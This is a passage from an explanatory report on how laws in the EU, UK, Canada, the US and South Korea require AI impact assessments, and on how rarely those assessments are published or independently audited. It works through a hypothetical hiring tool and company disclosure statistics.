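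Employers will be most tempted to copy from the developer when filling in the top half of the table. An employer that pastes in the developer's stakeholder list will produce a document that looks complete, but the developer wrote that list for a typical customer. The tool's trouble with foreign qualifications, for example, matters much more in a care home where most staff came from abroad than elsewhere.

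Reuse can also spread errors across several documents. If the developer claims in its documentation, without evidence, that the tool treats all ages equally, the employer's DPIA and a council's FRIA could repeat the claim. An auditor might then think the three documents confirm one another, when all of them rely on the developer's untested claim.

### Publication and outside checks

None of the four duties generally requires an independent audit of the assessment.

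| Duty | Who must receive the document | Publication | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA | The regulator, if a high risk remains or if it asks | Not required | Not required |
| FRIA | The market surveillance authority | A summary, if the deployer is a public authority | Not required |
| Risk management | The authority, if it asks | Not required | Only as part of an outside conformity assessment |
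| Conformity assessment | The authority, if it asks | The declaration, in an EU database | For some biometric systems and some regulated products |

The database will be an improvement for the public sector. When a public authority registers its use of a listed high-risk system, it must normally enter a summary of its FRIA and of any DPIA. Police, migration and border authorities register in a section closed to the public. Banks and insurers must send their FRIAs to the authority, but the AI Act doesn't require them to publish even a summary.

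An outside conformity assessment comes closest to an independent audit before release. The outside body examines the developer's technical documentation, including its risk management, and can ask for more tests. But it does not check the deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment, which the deployer may not have started yet.

Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office may also appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor the systems it supervises, but it does not have to. These systems include, with some exceptions, those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. They also include AI in very large online platforms, which already face yearly outside audits under the Digital Services Act. National authorities remain responsible for most deployers.

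### Regulators as outside readers

Self-assessments only work when independent and well-resourced bodies oversee them, according to FRA. In practice, oversight usually means that a regulator asks for the document. The clearest example is in the UK, where the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the GDPR rules on DPIAs that the country kept after leaving the EU.

#### Snap's five assessments

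Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, released a chatbot called My AI to paying subscribers in February 2023 and to all its UK users in April. It ran on OpenAI's technology, and many of its users were teenagers. The ICO began investigating that June.

Snap had assessed the risks of My AI before launching it, and by October 2023 it had written four versions of its DPIA. That month, the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice. It provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks of the new technology, particularly to children aged 13 to 17. The ICO warned that Snap might have to stop offering My AI in the UK until it had assessed those risks adequately.

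Snap submitted a fifth version of its assessment in November, which described the processing more fully and examined the risks to teenagers more closely. In May 2024 the ICO announced that the assessment now complied with the law. It closed the investigation without a fine or a final enforcement notice and said it would keep monitoring My AI.

This was an audit of the assessment's content, and it led to a better document. Snap had a DPIA at every point after the launch, so an auditor who checked only whether one existed would have passed the company.

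Snap produced an acceptable data protection impact assessment seven months after it had given its chatbot, My AI, to everyone, so the ICO's review could not protect the teenagers who had used it in the meantime. The ICO's conclusion covered only the assessment, not the chatbot's answers.

#### The recruitment audits

In November 2024 the ICO published *AI tools in recruitment*, which reports the results of its audits of companies that develop or supply software for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. The companies had agreed to the audits.

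The auditors found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred people's gender or ethnicity from their names and other details instead of having them report it, and the results were not accurate enough for monitoring bias. Some suppliers collected far more personal data than they needed and kept it indefinitely, building large databases of potential candidates without their knowledge.

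The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, including that suppliers process data fairly, collect less of it and explain to candidates how the AI uses it. The suppliers accepted all of them fully or in part. The ICO also advised employers on what to ask before buying an AI recruitment tool, starting with whether they have completed a DPIA.

The auditors examined the products as well as the paperwork. If a supplier's DPIA described its search function as "flexible filtering", a reader might never guess that one of the filters excluded women, but someone who looked at the product would see it. However, the audits covered companies that had volunteered, and the worst suppliers may have been less willing to be audited by a regulator. The report also doesn't name the companies, so an employer can't use it to check whether its own supplier had any of these problems.

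#### Cases in 2026

Regulators have since investigated missing assessments as well as poor ones. In February 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into X over sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had created with its Grok chatbot. The inquiry's questions included whether X had met its duty to carry out a DPIA.

In the same month the ICO fined Reddit £14.47 million for failing to protect children's data. Reddit had not assessed the risks to children in a DPIA before January 2025, although children had been using the site for years. This was only one of the failings behind the fine, and the case did not centre on AI.

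## Impact assessments required by law in Canada, the United States and South Korea

Canada's federal departments must fill in a questionnaire, and their score determines which further duties apply. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an employer judges for itself how much risk will remain after its safeguards. California and the US federal government require written assessments without a score. In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring assessments, but it repealed that requirement before it took effect. South Korea tells companies to try to assess their systems' effects on fundamental rights, but does not compel them to.

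### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning ones that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It covers about 97 institutions, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces or national security systems.

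The directive can apply even if an official makes the final decision, because it also covers systems that give the official a score or a summary. The government's examples include an AI tool that screens résumés for interviews, so a federal department that bought the hiring tool would need an assessment. The directive doesn't cover chatbots that direct people to government websites, so a Canadian GovGPT might not have needed an assessment.

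Private employers in Canada have no such duty. In June 2026 the Canadian government confirmed that it would rely on narrower measures, such as privacy reform, rather than a general AI law, according to *SCITUS* (2026), which adapts a US risk management framework for Canada.

#### From answers to a level

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The table shows how the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* divided them as of May 2026. The last column has invented scores for a small department that wants to use the hiring tool.

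| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Hiring tool (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 6 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 5 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 5 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 13 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 13 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 45 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | 55 |
| Mitigation score | 41 | 77 | 59 |

The software then works out the impact level:

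1. It adds up the points for risk to get the raw impact score.
2. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, it deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.
3. It converts the result into a percentage of the maximum raw impact score.

A result of up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

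The hiring tool's 45 points are 26.6% of a possible 169, which puts it just inside Level II. Its 59 mitigation points, 76.6% of a possible 77, are three short of the 62 it needs for a deduction. Suppose the team goes back to three one-point questions and now answers that it has consulted a group representing applicants, that the tool keeps an audit trail, and that the department has a process for testing the data for bias. The tool then qualifies for the deduction, which lowers its score from 45 to 38.25, or 22.6%, and moves it to Level I.

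The duties below come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and newer official guidance on peer review. The government amended the directive again in June 2025, so some details may have changed.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two reports |
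| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Who makes the final decision | The system may | The system may | A human | A human |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Special approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

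Because of the three new answers, the hiring tool no longer has to be peer reviewed, and applicants no longer have to be notified. The peer reviewer was the person who would have checked whether those answers were true.

If a system moved from Level III to Level II, the minimum number of reviewers would stay the same, but the department could let the system make final decisions without a human. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that at Levels III and IV, people must also be involved at specific points before the final decision.

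The deduction only changes the level of systems that score just above a boundary. In this example, a system with a raw score between 44 and 49 can fall to Level I, but one with 60 points stays at Level II however many safeguards the department reports. This limit is sensible because it stops departments from using safeguards to rate a very harmful system as having "little to no impact". But because the threshold is all-or-nothing, a team with 61 mitigation points has a strong reason to find one more, and no reason to add others once it reaches 62.

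Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. It is harder to defend for questions about risk, because a department that never asked how its supplier trained the hiring tool could get a lower impact score than one that asked and found a problem.

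In an older version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* questionnaire, answers stayed on the user's computer, and the government invited people to use the tool as often as they needed. Repeated use lets a team see during design which changes would reduce the impact. But if a team adjusts its answers until it gets the level it wants, nobody else sees the earlier attempts.

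Scores from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* are not comparable across years, because the questions and the maximum score have changed. A raw impact score of 40 would have meant Level II in an earlier edition, which had a maximum of 126, but would mean Level I now.

#### When the public sees it

A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. It must publish the second version, in English and French, on the government's open data portal. Since 2023 it has had to publish that version before launch, as the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains.

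Publishing the answers matters most at Level I, where nobody has to review them. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* include answers for a system that helps officials manage a backlog of claims. The system had a raw impact score of 30 on an older version of the assessment tool, which put it at Level I, so it needed no peer review. A claimant can read the answers and complain if they look wrong, but can't see the evidence behind them.

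#### Peer review

At Levels II to IV, the department must commission a peer review and publish either the full report or a plain-language summary before launch. This review comes closer to an audit of the assessment than anything in the European laws.

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer first compares the department's answers with the available evidence and confirms the impact level. If the assessment needs correcting, the reviewer should wait until the department has dealt with the discrepancies before continuing. The reviewer then examines data quality, fairness, privacy, security and other topics, and must state in the final report whether the department completed the assessment accurately.

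For the hiring tool, the reviewer might ask for notes from the consultation with applicants, look at the audit trail and read the bias test results. She doesn't have to repeat the tests, and she gets access to the model only "where possible". She could therefore miss the problem if the department convincingly misreported a test.

Reviewers may be academics, researchers from civil society groups, private contractors or officials from other parts of government. The department chooses them and may pay them. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and the government recommends picking people from outside the department. It also warns that two departments reviewing each other's work may look biased.

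Some reviewers are less independent than others. IRIU's *Peer Review by Shared Services Canada* (2026), a listing copied from the government's portal, records a review of the immigration department's system for sorting visitor applications. Shared Services Canada provides IT services to other federal departments, so it was reviewing a customer's system. Its staff do not meet a strict definition of independent auditors, though they may have been expert and frank.

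*SCITUS* describes Level IV as requiring an "independent audit", but the official guide requires two independent peer review reports, and the department can choose who writes them. The directive also preserves the government's right to test suppliers' software and to let outsiders audit it, but does not require either.

#### Whether departments comply

The Logic, a Canadian business news site, found that only two tools had gone through the assessment in the directive's early years. By 2024, departments had published just 18 assessments, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*.

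These figures do not give a compliance rate, because the number of systems that needed an assessment is unknown. In November 2025 the government released a register of its AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86% were for internal use. Many of those would not need an assessment. For example, a tool that summarises news articles for staff is not used to make decisions about people.

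Das and colleagues also found that the register mostly omits the judgment and training officials need to use the systems, and how uncertain the results are. None of the fields they describe records whether a system had an impact assessment. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa had suggested that the register link to the assessments, which were supposed to be on the portal, and noted that "some are".

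An auditor could learn a lot by comparing the register with the list of published assessments and asking departments why a particular system has no published assessment. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government built the register partly from access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. The register may therefore include systems whose departments never published an assessment.

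The Secretariat oversees compliance, and its officials have considered stronger checks. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the later amendments, proposed that before launching each system, departments send the Secretariat a summary of how it met the directive. A senior official in the same department would approve the summary, so it would still be a self-assessment, but the Secretariat would know that the system existed.

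### Colorado's repealed requirement

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies that used high-risk AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to write an impact assessment every year. They would have had to give it to the attorney general on request but not to the public. The law would also have required them to run a risk management programme and report algorithmic discrimination, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

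None of this took effect. Lawmakers postponed the start date to 30 June 2026, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, with broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Most of the new law applies from 1 January 2027.

Colorado's new law drops the impact assessment and the risk management programme. Duball reports in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* that it requires developers to disclose a system's intended and harmful uses, the categories of data behind it and instructions for human oversight. Company assessment forms often cover the same topics, so developers will still have to write much of the same material, but they no longer have to weigh the harms against the benefits or say what they will do about the harms.

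Colorado's new law will give explanations to people affected by AI-assisted decisions, in a system modelled on US credit reporting law, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). An applicant ranked 400th by a hiring tool may find an explanation more useful than an impact assessment she would never have seen. But explanations come after the decision, and one applicant's explanation is unlikely to reveal that the tool ranks everyone over 50 too low.

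Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Enforcement may not begin in January. LawFuel reported that Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law and that a court had put enforcement on hold until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to file that request until the state finishes writing its detailed rules.

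Colorado's separate privacy law still requires a data protection assessment for some risky profiling of consumers. That law excludes job applicants, so it does not require an assessment of the hiring tool.

### California's privacy risk assessments

California has kept its assessment requirement. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026 and apply to businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds. These businesses must assess the risks before they start certain activities, including selling personal information and using automated technology to make significant decisions about people, meaning decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or healthcare.

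The rules cover the hiring tool if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business relies on the output without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The recruiter who reads the top 30 applications probably does all of this for those applicants, but nobody does it for the other 770, so the employer would be unwise to assume that the rules do not apply.

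The employer writes the assessment, and must involve the staff who will work with the data. The document covers:

- the purpose of the processing and the categories of personal information
- how the business will collect, use and keep that information
- the benefits, and the negative effects on people's privacy
- the planned safeguards
- whether the business will go ahead, and who approved the decision

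Most company forms leave out the last item. The regulations also state that the goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits. But the employer weighs them, and the rules do not set a number for either the risks or the benefits.

A developer that trained a hiring tool on personal information and supplies the tool to employers must give them the facts they need for their own assessments. This could help an employer if the developer's salesperson would otherwise refuse to discuss the training data.

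Businesses must review their assessments at least every three years and update them within 45 days of a material change. They have until the end of 2027 to write the first assessment for processing that began before 2026 and continues.

#### What the agency receives

From April 2028, a business must report to the agency each year how many assessments it has carried out and for which kinds of activity. An executive must sign the report under penalty of perjury. The business has to supply the full assessments only if the agency or the state's attorney general demands them, and it then has 30 days to do so. The rules do not require it to publish them.

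The executive has a stronger incentive to be truthful than someone signing Microsoft's form, because a false statement could be a crime. But the signature mainly confirms that the business did the assessment, not that every claim in it is correct. An employer could truthfully report that it had assessed the hiring tool even if the assessment overlooked older applicants.

The same package of California regulations requires some businesses to have yearly cybersecurity audits by a qualified, objective and independent professional, who may be an employee. It does not require audits of risk assessments.

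From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must also notify people beforehand, explain decisions on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. New York City's rules for hiring tools instead require a yearly bias audit of the tool itself.

### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget set the rules for US federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency that chose interviewees mainly by a hiring tool's ranking would probably be using high-impact AI.

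The agency must complete an impact assessment before it deploys such a system. The assessment states the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and the plan for reassessment. It must also include the results of an independent review, and an official must accept the risk.

The California rules lack such a review, but the memorandum's "independent" reviewer is someone within the agency who was not directly involved in developing the AI, so the process resembles an internal audit. A colleague from another office could check whether the team had really compared applicants' ages, but might find it awkward to tell the agency's leaders that a project they had announced was not ready.

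Agencies do not have to publish the assessment, but they publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. Outsiders can therefore often learn that a system exists and whether the agency considers it high-impact. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use, but must track the waiver and report it to the Office of Management and Budget.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements for existing high-impact uses or stop using them. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, then asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, while others had reclassified uses or still had steps to finish. A few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

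An agency may reclassify a use in good faith, for example if it first labelled a translation tool high-impact out of caution. But reclassification is also the easiest way to avoid an assessment. To tell which has happened, an auditor would have to examine the uses the agency removed from the list as well as those that remained.

Agencies had struggled with easier requirements before. The previous memorandum, M-24-10, required them to publish plans for how they would comply. *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* (Tobin-Miyaji, 2024) found that only about half did so by the September 2024 deadline. Tobin-Miyaji works for EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, but anyone could check whether a plan was online.

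### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it, and puts extra duties on those that provide "high-impact" AI. These are systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights in areas such as energy, healthcare, transport, public services, and hiring and loan decisions.

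Under Article 35, a company that offers a product or service using high-impact AI must "endeavour" to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights in advance. The company does not have to complete the assessment, send it to the government or publish it. The Act's fines, up to 30 million won (about $20,000), apply to other failures, such as not telling users they are dealing with AI.

Companies do have a commercial reason to write an impact assessment, because government bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority to products that have had one. The developer of the hiring tool might write one to win a contract with the city of Busan, even if private customers never asked for it. But the priority is based on having an assessment, so a thin one may help a sale as much as a careful one unless the buyer reads it.

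Providers of high-impact AI in South Korea also have duties that are stricter than the assessment. They must make and carry out plans for managing risks, protecting users and explaining results, arrange human oversight, and keep documents showing what they did. The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate companies and order them to correct violations of these duties. If a company had written an impact assessment, an inspector could use the documents to check some of its claims.

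The Act also encourages providers to have high-impact AI tested or certified before release, again without making it compulsory.

### Who reads and checks the assessments

Canada is the only one of the five that requires an expert to check some assessments and publish the findings. Its reviewers can come from outside government, but they don't have to.

| Law | Who writes it | Who receives it | Is it public? | Must anyone independent check it? |
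|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | The federal department | The public | Yes, before launch | Peer review at Levels II to IV, by experts whom the department selects |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Nobody | Nobody | No assessment required | No |
| California's regulations | The business that uses the data | The regulator or attorney general, on request | No | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The federal agency | Officials within the agency | Not required | A reviewer within the agency who did not help develop the AI |
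| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The provider, if it can | Nobody by default | Not required | No |

California has the clearest rule on reusing existing assessments. A business may rely on one it wrote for another purpose if it adds any information the regulations require that is missing. An employer with a European DPIA for the hiring tool would have most of the material. An employer with only a completed copy of Microsoft's 2022 form would have to add, among other things, how long it keeps applicants' data and whether it has decided to go ahead with the tool.

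South Korean law provides for an assessment by the company itself, so an existing document could suffice if it deals properly with fundamental rights. In Canada and the US federal government, a department or agency can use a supplier's assessment as evidence but must complete its own. Colorado no longer requires an assessment, though Goodwin expects companies to keep using AI governance frameworks to show that they took reasonable care.

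## How many companies report assessments and outside audits

Even laws that require companies to write impact assessments rarely require them to publish the assessments. Anyone who wants to know how common assessments are therefore has to count the companies that mention them publicly or ask companies directly.

The largest count, from the AI Company Data Initiative, covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, *Responsible AI in practice*, 2026). About 28% of the companies report some kind of AI impact assessment. Probably about five companies report an outside audit of their safeguards against bias.

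### How the initiative counted

The researchers gave more places in the sample to sectors where they thought AI posed greater risks to workers and human rights. Within each sector they favoured companies with a high market value and many employees, then adjusted the list so that roughly 60% came from developed markets. Investors could also nominate companies. Ten investors, who together manage $1.2 trillion, support the initiative.

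The sample therefore leans towards large listed companies, which have more lawyers and compliance staff than most, so the results probably make business as a whole look better than it is. AI developers that were privately held in 2025, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, may not be in the sample.

A language model then read each company's public documents, including annual reports, privacy policies and web pages on responsible AI. It was allowed to fill in an answer only if the document stated it explicitly. Anything that needed interpretation went into a separate notes field. For example, if the company behind the hiring tool wrote in its privacy policy that it carries out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before introducing any AI system, that statement would count, but a statement that it "thinks carefully about how AI affects people" should not.

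Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample by hand, but the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO give no error rate. Companies could also correct and add to their entries. The Foundation thanks only 14 companies for sharing their practices directly, so nearly all the answers presumably come from documents.

### What the percentages are percentages of

Of the 2,972 companies, 836 (28%) report at least one type of assessment. Some readers take the figures for particular types as shares of all the companies, and others take them as shares of the 836. The table shows how much the results differ between the two readings.

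| Type of assessment | Reported share | Companies, if the share is of all 2,972 | Companies, if the share is of the 836 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection (DPIA) | 18% | About 535 | About 150 |
| Privacy | 14.5% | About 430 | About 120 |
| Environmental | 11% | About 325 | About 90 |
| Human rights | 7% | About 210 | About 60 |
| Ethical | 5% | About 150 | About 40 |

The page of key statistics introduces the environmental and human rights figures with the words "Of the companies that do", so Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* treats both as shares of the companies that assess. But according to the main text, fewer than one in ten companies claim to carry out human rights assessments, and about eight in nine do not report environmental ones. Both statements fit a base of all 2,972 companies.

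The totals also suggest that the last column is wrong. Each of the 836 companies reported at least one type of assessment, so the numbers in that column should add up to at least 836, but they add up to about 460. The column could be right only if some 370 companies had reported nothing except a sixth type, and Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO name no sixth type. With all companies as the base, the total is about 1,650, or roughly two types for each company that reported any.

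Fowler, the Foundation's director of responsible business, mixes the two bases in *The human cost of the AI governance gap*, treating the data protection and privacy figures as shares of the companies that assess, but the human rights and ethical figures as shares of all companies. On that reading, more companies would report human rights assessments (210) than DPIAs (150), which contradicts the original finding that companies concentrate on privacy and compliance.

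#### The environmental figure

In late 2025 the same initiative announced that 3% of companies assessed the environmental impact of their AI, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *97% of Companies Fail to Measure AI's Environmental Impact*. A few months later the figure was 11%.

So many companies are unlikely to have started assessing between the two analyses. The earlier analysis covered a much smaller sample, just over 1,000 companies according to Context's *In Data*, and divided them into 13 sectors instead of 11. It also seems to have measured something different. Fowler (2026), in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*, describes the 97% as companies that failed to consider matters such as energy use and carbon footprint when deciding whether to deploy AI. A company that commissioned an environmental assessment of its data centres but didn't consider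 electricity use when buying a chatbot would count towards the 11% but not the 3%.

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO don't explain the change. If the 11% were a share of the 836 companies, it would be about 90 companies, or 3% of the full sample, which matches the older figure. The text and the addition above still suggest that the 11% is a share of the full sample, but this environmental figure is the least certain of the five.

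### What the count can miss

Fowler also writes that 72% of companies "do not conduct any impact assessment" for AI, but the data show only that 72% do not *report* one. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO themselves acknowledge that a lack of disclosure does not confirm inaction.

Some of the companies that don't report assessments probably do assess their systems. The sample includes 802 companies from Europe and the UK, where the law requires a DPIA for high-risk uses of personal data but doesn't require anyone to publish it. Only about 535 companies in the full global sample report DPIAs. Even if all of them were European or British, a third of the companies in the region would not have reported one. Some of those may have no high-risk uses, but others have probably written DPIAs without disclosing them, since a company gains little by announcing that it has identified ways its product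 might hurt people.

The count could also be too high, because it records companies' claims, which nobody checked against the files. Callaghan Innovation would have been counted in September 2024, when its FAQs cited an impact assessment for GovGPT, even though the copy it released the following month was unsigned and contained contradictions. The published method also doesn't explain how the language model distinguished a DPIA for an AI system from one for an ordinary customer database.

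A more basic limitation is that these figures count companies rather than AI systems. A bank that assessed one of its 201 systems counts the same as a bank that assessed all of them. To work out the share of AI systems with an assessment, an outsider would need to know how many systems each company has, but only 2.7% of the companies, about 80, report keeping a formal register of their AI models.

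The five categories also don't fit companies' forms well. Microsoft's form covers privacy only lightly and human rights in a single question, so a company that used it for every product might belong under "ethical", the rarest type, or in no category. The most common type, the DPIA, is the one European law requires, so much of the 28% may reflect companies obeying data protection law rather than choosing to examine their AI.

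More disclosure would not necessarily solve these problems. Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025), which examines companies' financial and sustainability reports, found that companies were disclosing more about AI but that the uneven quality of the information limited its usefulness.

### About five companies with an outside audit

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 9% of companies say they have controls to reduce bias in their AI, and that 2% of this group list a third-party audit among those controls. They do not give counts, but 9% of the 2,972 companies is about 267, and 2% of 267 is about five.

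Both percentages are rounded, so the true number could be anywhere from about four to seven companies. The 9% could be between 8.5% and 9.5%, or 253 to 282 companies, and the 2% could be between 1.5% and 2.5%. Five in 2,972 is roughly one company in 600.

The total is so small that one misread web page would change it by a fifth. The real number of audits is probably higher, if only because New York City requires a yearly bias audit of some hiring tools and the sample includes 600 North American companies. A company may publish such an audit on a recruitment page without mentioning it in its annual report.

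These are also audits of the system, so they do not show that anyone outside the five companies checked their impact assessments. An unknown number of the 836 companies that report assessments, possibly none, have had one audited.

Human checks inside the company are more common, though still rare. About 12% of all the companies report a policy requiring a person to oversee their AI systems, compared with 29% of the 836 that report an assessment. The other 71% of those 836 may have identified harms without saying publicly who would step in if one occurred. For the hiring tool, the company would have left out the name or job title of someone authorized to switch it off.

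### A stricter test for technology companies

Technology companies might be expected to do better, since many of them sell AI or the chips and networks it needs. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which rates large companies on their social and environmental record, looked for evidence from 200 of the most influential ones. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* gives these results:

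| What the company made public | Companies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Principles for ethical AI | 77 |
| Respect for human rights as part of those principles | 41 |
| A commitment to a regional or international AI framework | 38 |
| An explanation of how it governs AI internally | 24 |
| Proof of comprehensive human rights impact assessments of its AI | 0 |

The World Benchmarking Alliance's count is zero, while about 210 companies report human rights assessments in the AI Company Data Initiative's dataset, mostly because the two used different standards of proof. The AI Company Data Initiative accepted a sentence in an annual report. The World Benchmarking Alliance wanted companies to disclose what an assessment covered, which groups of people it considered, which functions of the AI it examined and what it found. Companies that claimed to have done suitable assessments rarely disclosed any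 of this.

The World Benchmarking Alliance credited six companies with human rights assessments of AI in 2023 and 16 in 2024, but later found none. It has strengthened its criteria since 2024, so the fall from 16 to zero probably doesn't mean that 16 companies stopped doing them. The alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (July 2026) again found none.

The alliance runs a coalition of investors and campaign groups that presses technology companies to disclose more, so a result of zero helps its case. But a company that disagrees can easily challenge the finding by pointing to a published assessment. The alliance also shows companies its draft findings and lets them submit further public evidence before it finishes.

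Companies leave out the details that are important to an auditor. Suppose the maker of the hiring tool announced that it had "conducted a human rights impact assessment of our AI products". A reader could not tell whether the assessment covered the hiring tool or only a translation feature, or whether it considered applicants as well as recruiters.

### Asking companies directly

Public documents leave out what companies keep private, so asking companies directly should give a fuller picture. But companies can decline to answer, and those with assessments or audits to report have more reason to reply.

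The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) describes how 64 investors working with the alliance, who together manage $11.3 trillion, contacted 76 technology companies about subjects that included impact assessments. Over three years, 52 companies responded in some way and 31 agreed to a meeting. Of the world's five largest technology companies, only Microsoft took an active part.

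In the conversations, companies described more assessment than the public record suggests. At SAP, a German software company, every AI project must go through an ethics assessment. SAP has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years and turns down projects that don't meet its standards. Nokia screens all its uses of AI and brings in a human rights expert when the screening flags a risk. When Spark, a telecoms company in New Zealand, buys AI from a supplier, its own employees must assess whether the supplier meets the company's requirements on privacy, security and safety.

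Some manufacturers replied that they used AI too little to need an ethical commitment, and one chipmaker said its role was to make chips efficient and reliable for the companies that develop algorithms. The companies were describing themselves to shareholders they want to keep happy, so their replies are better evidence that a procedure exists than that anyone follows it.

Survey figures can be much higher. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO cite one that 67% of companies carry out formal risk assessments of AI models they get from other firms. This is hard to compare with their own figure of 28%, because a risk assessment of a supplier's model may cover only the buyer's losses, such as those from a data leak or a lawsuit. They also don't say in that passage who answered the survey or who paid for it. Both matter because companies that sell compliance software often sponsor surveys of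 their potential customers.

A better source may eventually come from the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a questionnaire for organisations that develop advanced AI. The methods a developer can tick include impact assessments, such as data protection and fundamental rights assessments, and red-teaming by independent third parties. Microsoft's 2025 transparency report on its red-teaming was a response to the same Hiroshima process.

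Completing the form is voluntary, so readers cannot rely on it to compare all large developers. Its two boxes also describe separate activities. A developer could truthfully tick both if its own staff had written the assessment and an outside laboratory had attacked the model, even if neither group had seen the other's work.

### When an outsider writes the assessment

Some companies pay outsiders to write human rights assessments. The best-known example is Microsoft's assessment of the technology it licenses to law enforcement agencies. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance, it is the only one that comes close to meeting the stricter criteria.

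Microsoft agreed to a human rights assessment after a complaint from shareholders. They were concerned that government agencies were using its products to commit human rights abuses, particularly against Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour, and argued that working with such agencies went against the company's own policies. Microsoft hired human rights experts at the law firm Foley Hoag for the assessment. The published version explains its scope and methods and gives detailed findings and recommendations. The World Benchmarking Alliance found that no other platform company had released detailed findings from a human rights assessment.

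This is more than a customer can learn from almost any other company. An outside author also has less reason than a product team to play down a harm, and can start from the people affected instead of the product's features. But Foley Hoag wrote a new assessment rather than auditing one of Microsoft's.

The hiring tool's developer claims on its internal form that the tool treats all ages equally, though nobody tested this. The developer hires a law firm, which interviews rejected applicants, reads research on age discrimination and recommends more monitoring. The firm's document could be excellent while the false claim stays in the internal form, because nobody asked the lawyers to read that form. An auditor of the form would have asked for the test results and found that there were none.

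An assessment written by an outside law firm may itself need an audit. The lawyers rely on what the company's engineers tell them, and they choose which communities to interview. Someone who wasn't involved would have to check whether the sources support the conclusions. Like a paid auditor, the firm also depends on its client for money.

Microsoft's assessment also came too late to inform the original decision to release, because the shareholders were worried about products that agencies already had. The assessment could still influence future contracts, but it did not help the people whom the police had watched or searched in the meantime.

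### Audits of the assessments themselves

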